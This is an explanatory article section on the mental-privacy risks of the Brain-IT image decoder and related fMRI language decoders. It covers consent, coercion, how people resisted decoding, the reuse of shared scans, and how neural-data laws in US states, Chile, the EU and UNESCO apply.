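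Whether the term "mind-reading" misleads readers depends largely on the description that follows it. Readers told that a "mind-reading" tool reconstructs what a person is looking at would correctly guess that it can't reveal what someone with closed eyes is thinking about, whereas they would guess that an AI that "reads thoughts" can.

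## Does it threaten the privacy of thought?

Brain-IT's published experiments revealed nothing private, because the researchers already had every photograph the participants looked at. The worry is that Brain-IT or its successors could reveal private information about people who haven't consented.

Irani's group says its research poses no risk to human privacy, because thoughts don't "float" in the air and so nobody can decode them without the person's collaboration. The statement appears in *Decoding your thoughts from brain activity*, CORDIS's summary of the group's EU-funded MindReading project.

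One objection is that Brain-IT requires much less cooperation from the person being scanned, because it cuts the scanning time needed for pictures of similar quality from about 40 hours to one. A scanner running eight hours a day for 250 days a year could collect 40 hours from each of 50 people, or one hour from each of 2,000.

People can also cooperate against their will. In its report on Brain-IT, 财联社 mentions fears that someone could use the technology to extract thoughts by force. It also describes a 2017 article in the *Journal of Law and the Biosciences* on brain-based lie detection for defendants, prisoners and potential jurors, which included a warning about coercive uses. Such coercion could resemble the way polygraphs, an older kind of lie detector, are used now. Many US courts and parole boards require people convicted of sex offences to take polygraph tests as a condition of release,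 and those who don't cooperate may go to prison.

Some groups have historical reasons to distrust assurances about brain research. Sankaran and Chiong (2026), in *Speech Restoration & Mental Surveillance as Conflicting Ethical Concerns*, recall that in the 1970s the US government funded research into controlling urban unrest with brain surgery and electrical stimulation. Promoters of such surgery targeted Black prisoners and psychiatric patients.

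### Cooperation without consent

The cooperation argument confuses a person's behaviour in the scanner with their agreement to how the recording is used. Decoding requires only the behaviour. *Brain2GAN*, a paper on another image decoder, makes much the same argument as Irani's group, that the method needed extensive data and constant, complete cooperation. Yet its subjects were laboratory primates with surgical implants, and although they could learn to look at a screen, they couldn't consent.

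A volunteer might cooperate without knowing what the scans are for, since adapting Brain-IT to someone only requires them to look at ordinary photographs while being scanned. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin adapt their language decoder with short silent films, such as Pixar's. Hospitals and laboratories often show films to keep people still, particularly children, so someone could in principle record the necessary data during a scan for another purpose.

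The films also have a good medical purpose. *Rapid cortical mapping with cross-participant encoding models* used silent films to transfer an encoder of word meanings from one person to another, which could help map these meanings in the brains of children and people who have trouble understanding language. Some of these people would need someone else to consent for them.

Brain-IT could not use an ordinary hospital MRI scan, because it shows the brain's anatomy and not its changing activity. A secret recording would need a functional scan, and someone would have to know which picture or film was on the screen at each moment.

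### How people defeated a language decoder

The best-known test of resistance used an earlier version of the UT Austin decoder, which Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues published in 2023. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), three people listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner. The researchers built a separate decoder for each person.

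The decoder builds up a text in steps, as explained in Scientific American's *A Brain Scanner Combined with an AI Language Model*:

1. GPT-1, an early language model, suggests words that could plausibly come next.
2. An encoder predicts the brain activity that each candidate text would produce in this person.
3. The program keeps the candidates whose predictions best match the real scan, then repeats the process.

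The decoder usually produces a paraphrase. When a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", it produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". Its output matched the meaning of the story better than chance at 72% to 82% of the time points. Participants also imagined telling one of five short stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoder's output. This comes closer to reading private thoughts than any of Brain-IT's published tests.

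Tang and colleagues then tested two possible protections. They applied each person's decoder to somebody else's scans, and it failed. They also asked participants to resist while a story played, either by naming and imagining animals or by silently telling themselves a different story. The decoder could no longer recover the story they were hearing.

This is good evidence that a person could block that decoder in 2023, but it doesn't show that resistance will always work. According to NIH, the training data came from members of the lab, who presumably knew more than most people about what might confuse it. A frightened suspect might find it harder to keep up a mental task for an hour. In *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans* (Freeman, 2023), Tang warns that these protections could change as the technology improves, and argues for policies on mental privacy. In a comment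 published by the Science Media Centre at the time, another scientist said there was "likely a very long way to go" before scanners could detect people's thoughts.

### Which protections does Brain-IT weaken?

The decoder failed on other people's brains partly because of its design. Each of the 2023 decoders had learned how the voxels of one brain respond and could not find the equivalent voxels in another. Brain-IT solves this problem for pictures with shared functional clusters and an hour of scans.

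In 2023, scientists disagreed about whether decoders would come to need less tailoring to each person. Martin Schrimpf, a computational neuroscientist at EPFL in Lausanne, guessed that they would, as researchers discovered what brains have in common. Huth expected more accurate models to need more tailoring. So far Schrimpf looks closer to the truth, partly because in 2025 Tang and Huth cut the training time for a new person from about 16 hours to one.

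The hour of training scans that Brain-IT needs from a new person may not remain a barrier either. ZEBRA and *The Pictorial Cortex* reconstruct pictures without any training scans from that person, although ZEBRA's reconstructions are much less accurate than Brain-IT's. The person still has to lie in a scanner while their brain activity is recorded.

UT Austin reports that people can still make the improved language decoder's results unusable by thinking other thoughts. No equivalent test of Brain-IT appears to exist, and the outcome is hard to predict. A language decoder relies on brain areas that process meaning, and thinking of another story interferes with their activity. Brain-IT also uses early visual areas, which respond to the edges and contrast a person sees, whatever they are thinking about. Silently naming animals while looking at a kitchen might therefore disrupt Brain-IT's semantic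 branch more than its low-level one. Researchers could test this in a single session by scanning an existing participant with and without the distracting task.

Physical resistance is simpler. People can close their eyes, which leaves no picture to reconstruct, or spoil the recording by looking away or moving their heads. A head movement of two millimetres shifts the brain by more than the width of an NSD voxel. Guards could strap a prisoner's head in place, but they would also have to control the prisoner's eyes. Sedation would stop the movement but also the normal visual response. Threats would be more practical than force, because they could make the prisoner keep still and look at the pictures.

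Even then, the guards would only recover the picture they had shown the prisoner. To learn a secret, they would need to decode a memory or an imagined scene, and the prisoner could imagine something else.

They might do better to test whether the prisoner recognises a photograph, such as one of a crime scene. That requires a classifier but no reconstruction. Melina Uncapher and colleagues tested the idea with faces in 2015. Their classifier could tell from fMRI whether people recognised a face when they answered honestly, but it became unreliable and sometimes gave the reverse answer when people tried to hide what they remembered.

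An inaccurate decoder could also do harm. Suppose investigators used a future version of Brain-IT on a witness's memory of a street, and the image generator added a knife to somebody's hand. The knife would look as real as the rest of the picture. In Kim and colleagues' test, Brain-IT without its predicted scans reproduced the exact kind of object only about half the time, even though participants were looking at the photographs rather than remembering them.

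Sankaran and Chiong propose comparing the risks of speech decoders by asking whether the signals they use reflect an intention to communicate. Activity in the areas that control speech appears when a person deliberately tries to speak. Activity that reflects meaning also appears when a person is keeping a thought private, so decoding it poses a greater risk. Brain-IT would fall into the riskier group by this test, since the visual cortex responds whether or not a person wants to share what they see. However, the images it reconstructs are less sensitive than inner speech as long as an experimenter chooses the pictures.

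### Scans that researchers have already shared

If someone runs a decoder on a scan recorded years ago, the person who was scanned can no longer resist it. Cathy Kipp, the legislator who sponsored Colorado's neural-data law, raised this problem with The Colorado Sun (2025), asking how much someone might be able to learn in five years from recordings made now.

Brain-IT shows that existing brain scans can reveal more as methods improve, without the participants doing anything more. Allen and colleagues published the NSD more than three years before Beliy and colleagues reported reconstructions from it that were better than any earlier ones. The group's encoder also predicted responses in older datasets better when it was trained on the NSD as well, so new recordings from some people can make old recordings of others more informative.

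Better reconstruction reveals little in most picture experiments, because the pictures are already known. Scans of people resting and letting their minds wander could be more sensitive, and researchers have shared thousands of them. No current system can turn such a scan into a record of the person's thoughts. If one ever could, it would probably work best on people who had also provided many hours of training data, such as the eight NSD participants, who have given more than almost anyone.

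A decoder fitted to a person could also work on that person's other scans. Brain-IT stores what it learns about a new person as voxel embeddings. If a laboratory kept these and could align the person's new scans with the earlier ones, it wouldn't need to collect another hour of training scans.

Old scans can also reveal things about people without anyone decoding their thoughts. In *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy*, Ienca (2026) distinguishes a narrow and a broad sense of mental privacy. The narrow sense concerns decoding what somebody is thinking, feeling or perceiving, which includes visual reconstruction. The broad sense covers statistical inferences from brain data, such as a person's risk of depression. An insurer could use such a prediction to raise somebody's premium without learning what they think. Ienca warns that developers could adapt the same model for either purpose by changing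 what they train it to predict.

Removing names from brain scans does not fully protect people's privacy. In 2015, Emily Finn and colleagues compared patterns of connected activity in 126 people's brains and could match two scans of the same person more than 90% of the time. To identify someone this way, an outsider would need a second scan with the person's name attached, which a hospital or employer might have.

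Trained models may also leak their training data. Irani's group warns in its grant summary that researchers can recover a neural network's training data from its parameters, with severe implications for privacy. A hospital that published a decoder trained on its patients might therefore reveal something about their scans. This matters less for Brain-IT, because its training scans are already public.

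Consent forms written before such decoders existed may permit future research in general terms, which can make reuse lawful even if the participant never imagined this kind of analysis. Stricter rules would make research like Brain-IT harder, since the Weizmann group could build it without scanning anyone only because others had shared their data. A compromise would be to let approved researchers analyse sensitive scans on a secure server. The owners could then stop new uses, whereas they can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

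### What the law covers

Most new laws on neural data aim at companies that sell devices such as EEG headbands. They rarely reach the places where people have fMRI scans. The table gives the likely position as of early December 2026:

| Law or proposal | Laboratory | Hospital | Court or police |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | Yes, not binding | Yes, not binding | Yes, not binding |
| Colorado | Rarely | Rarely | No |
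| California | Larger businesses only | Rarely | No |
| Connecticut | Some companies | Rarely | No |
| Montana | Some companies | Usually exempt | No |
| Delaware, from 2027 | Companies above the size limit | Rarely | No |
| Vermont's privacy act, from 2028 | Companies above the size limit | Usually exempt | No |
| US MIND Act (proposed) | No direct rules | No direct rules | No direct rules |
| Chile's constitution | Yes | Yes | Yes, in principle |
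| EU data protection | Yes, if the person is identifiable | Yes | Yes, partly under separate rules |

The widest of these is the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which the organisation's 194 member states adopted in November 2025. According to a guide from three of UNESCO's national commissions, it covers data on the structure, activity and function of the nervous system, so even an anatomical scan would count. It prohibits coercion and recommends that states require either explicit consent or a legal basis for collecting and sharing neural data. The second option matters in court, because a state could pass a law allowing scans without consent. The Recommendation also opposes "arbitrary and/or unlawful" surveillance of mental states, but it isn't legally binding, as Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* notes.

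#### US states

Colorado's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) was the first US state law on neural data. *State Neural Data Laws, Summer 2025* (Spivack and Victory, 2025) compares it with the laws of California, Connecticut and Montana. The Colorado law requires consent, but it protects only data used or intended for identification, so it may not apply to a laboratory that reconstructs pictures without trying to identify anyone. It also covers only organisations that process data on more than 100,000 people a year or sell the data of at least 25,000, while the NSD has eight participants.

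California's law, in force since January 2025, applies only to for-profit businesses above certain limits. People can tell a business to restrict its use of their neural data, but the business doesn't need their permission first. This extra protection applies only when a business uses the data to infer characteristics about them. The law wouldn't cover a public university's scanner or a court.

Connecticut's rules, most of which took effect in July 2026, can apply to a company of any size that handles sensitive data. They require consent before a company sells neural data. Like Vermont's, they cover only data from the central nervous system, which includes brain scans.

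Montana's law, in force since October 2025, requires separate consent before an organisation passes brain data to others for research. That would address the reuse problem, but the law exempts government agencies, healthcare organisations covered by federal privacy rules and certain research bodies. It also excludes information about the downstream physical effects of neural activity, such as pupil dilation. A company's lawyer could argue that this excludes fMRI data, because the changes in blood oxygen that fMRI measures are also downstream effects, but a judge would probably still count fMRI as a recording of brain activity.

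The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to neurological rights and the use of artificial intelligence* (2026), signed on 18 May, recognises a right to "mental and neural data privacy" and to protection from unauthorised access to brain activity. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says legislators removed the enforceable parts before passing it. The final act contains only a statement of rights and an order for a report by January 2027.

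The other law, a general privacy act, is stronger but doesn't take effect until 2028. It applies to companies that handle the sensitive data of at least 3,000 consumers. They will need consent and may use neural data only as reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for. A company that records brain activity for a meditation app couldn't simply sell the recordings to the developer of an image decoder. Cooley considers it less clear whether the company could train its own AI on them to improve the app. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and records protected by HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are exempt.

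Delaware followed in September 2026 with a law that takes effect in January 2027. Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation, Protecting Delaware Residents and Businesses* (2026) gives the threshold as 10,000 consumers. The law requires consent to process neural data. It also protects some inferences drawn from other data, which could matter when a company uses brain recordings to predict a health condition.

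#### US federal law

Revision Legal's *Neural Data Added to Consumer Privacy Laws* reports that Congress had not enacted any neural-data bill as of 2026. Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act, in September 2025. It would have the Federal Trade Commission study the use of neural data and recommend rules, but it wouldn't give patients or research participants new rights over a scan.

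Another proposal, the SECURE Data Act, could remove protections. *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026), by the privacy campaign group EPIC, warns that the act would stop states from passing stronger privacy laws of their own.

For now, older rules provide most of the protection for brain scans. HIPAA covers fMRI data in hospital records, though it allows disclosure under a court order. The Common Rule, which governs most federally funded research on people, generally requires ethical review and informed consent for a new scanning study. But it usually doesn't cover research on data that can't readily be linked to a person. Participants are therefore well protected during the original study, but much less so if another group later downloads their scans.

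US courts have been sceptical of fMRI evidence. In 2012, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of lie-detection scans that a defendant, Lorne Semrau, had offered in his own defence. Whether the state could force a suspect into a scanner is less settled. The Constitution protects people from having to testify against themselves, but the Supreme Court has allowed compulsory blood tests because blood is physical evidence. Lawyers disagree about whether a brain scan is more like testimony or a blood test.

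#### Chile and the European Union

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. The protection extends beyond companies, so it could apply in a laboratory, hospital or court, although the amendment leaves the detailed conditions to later legislation.

In 2023, Chile's Supreme Court applied the country's constitutional amendment protecting brain data to EEG recordings. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had supported the amendment, sued Emotiv, a US company whose headset had recorded his brain activity. Emotiv argued that it had anonymised the data and that he had accepted its terms. The court ordered the company to delete his data and held that using it for research required his specific consent. A court that applied the same reasoning to shared fMRI scans could find a general agreement to "future research" inadequate.

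The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't mention neural data. Under the regulation, a brain scan counts as personal data if someone could reasonably identify the person scanned. A hospital scan would normally also count as health data, which gets stronger protection. A healthy volunteer's brain responses to photographs fit that category less clearly.

The GDPR limits the use of data for new purposes, but treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the researchers apply suitable safeguards. So even EU law may allow a laboratory to run a new decoder on old scans. A separate directive governs data in criminal investigations and allows the use of health data only when strictly necessary.

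### Are new "neurorights" needed?

Supporters of neurorights want the law to protect the mind explicitly. Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four such rights in 2017, including mental privacy and cognitive liberty (the right to control one's own mental life). In *Ethical Issues of Neurotechnology* (2021), UNESCO's bioethics committee considered whether protecting mental privacy requires new human rights. Opponents argue that international law already protects privacy and freedom of thought, and that a long list of new rights could weaken existing ones.

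Both sides can cite Chile's ruling, because the court relied on ordinary rules about consent to research as well as the new constitutional protection. California's constitution already recognises a fundamental right to privacy, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the neural-data bill. That right could help somebody scanned in a public laboratory, where the newer neural-data law wouldn't apply.

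The scope of a special right is also hard to define. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem* questions whether mental privacy is separate from other kinds of privacy, since many kinds of data can reveal mental activity. An eye tracker, for example, might show that a suspect recognises a face without measuring the brain. California's definition excludes information inferred from non-neural data. The UNESCO Recommendation covers both neural data and these inferences, which protects more people but means it applies to heart-rate monitors as well as brain scanners.

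Ienca now doubts that one framework can cover everything. He suggests asking for consent for a specific purpose when thoughts and perceptions are decoded. For statistical inferences, he prefers limits on reuse, a test of whether the inference is necessary and proportionate, and independent oversight. He argues that the need for interpretation doesn't make decoding harmless, since reading someone's diary also takes interpretation and is still a violation.

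Under this approach, a participant could let researchers reconstruct the photographs they viewed without letting them predict psychiatric illness from the same scans. Existing privacy law could impose such limits if legislators closed the gaps for research data. A new right would add more for a suspect in a police station, because an explicit ban on compulsory decoding would protect them without waiting for a court to decide whether brain activity is more like testimony or a blood sample.
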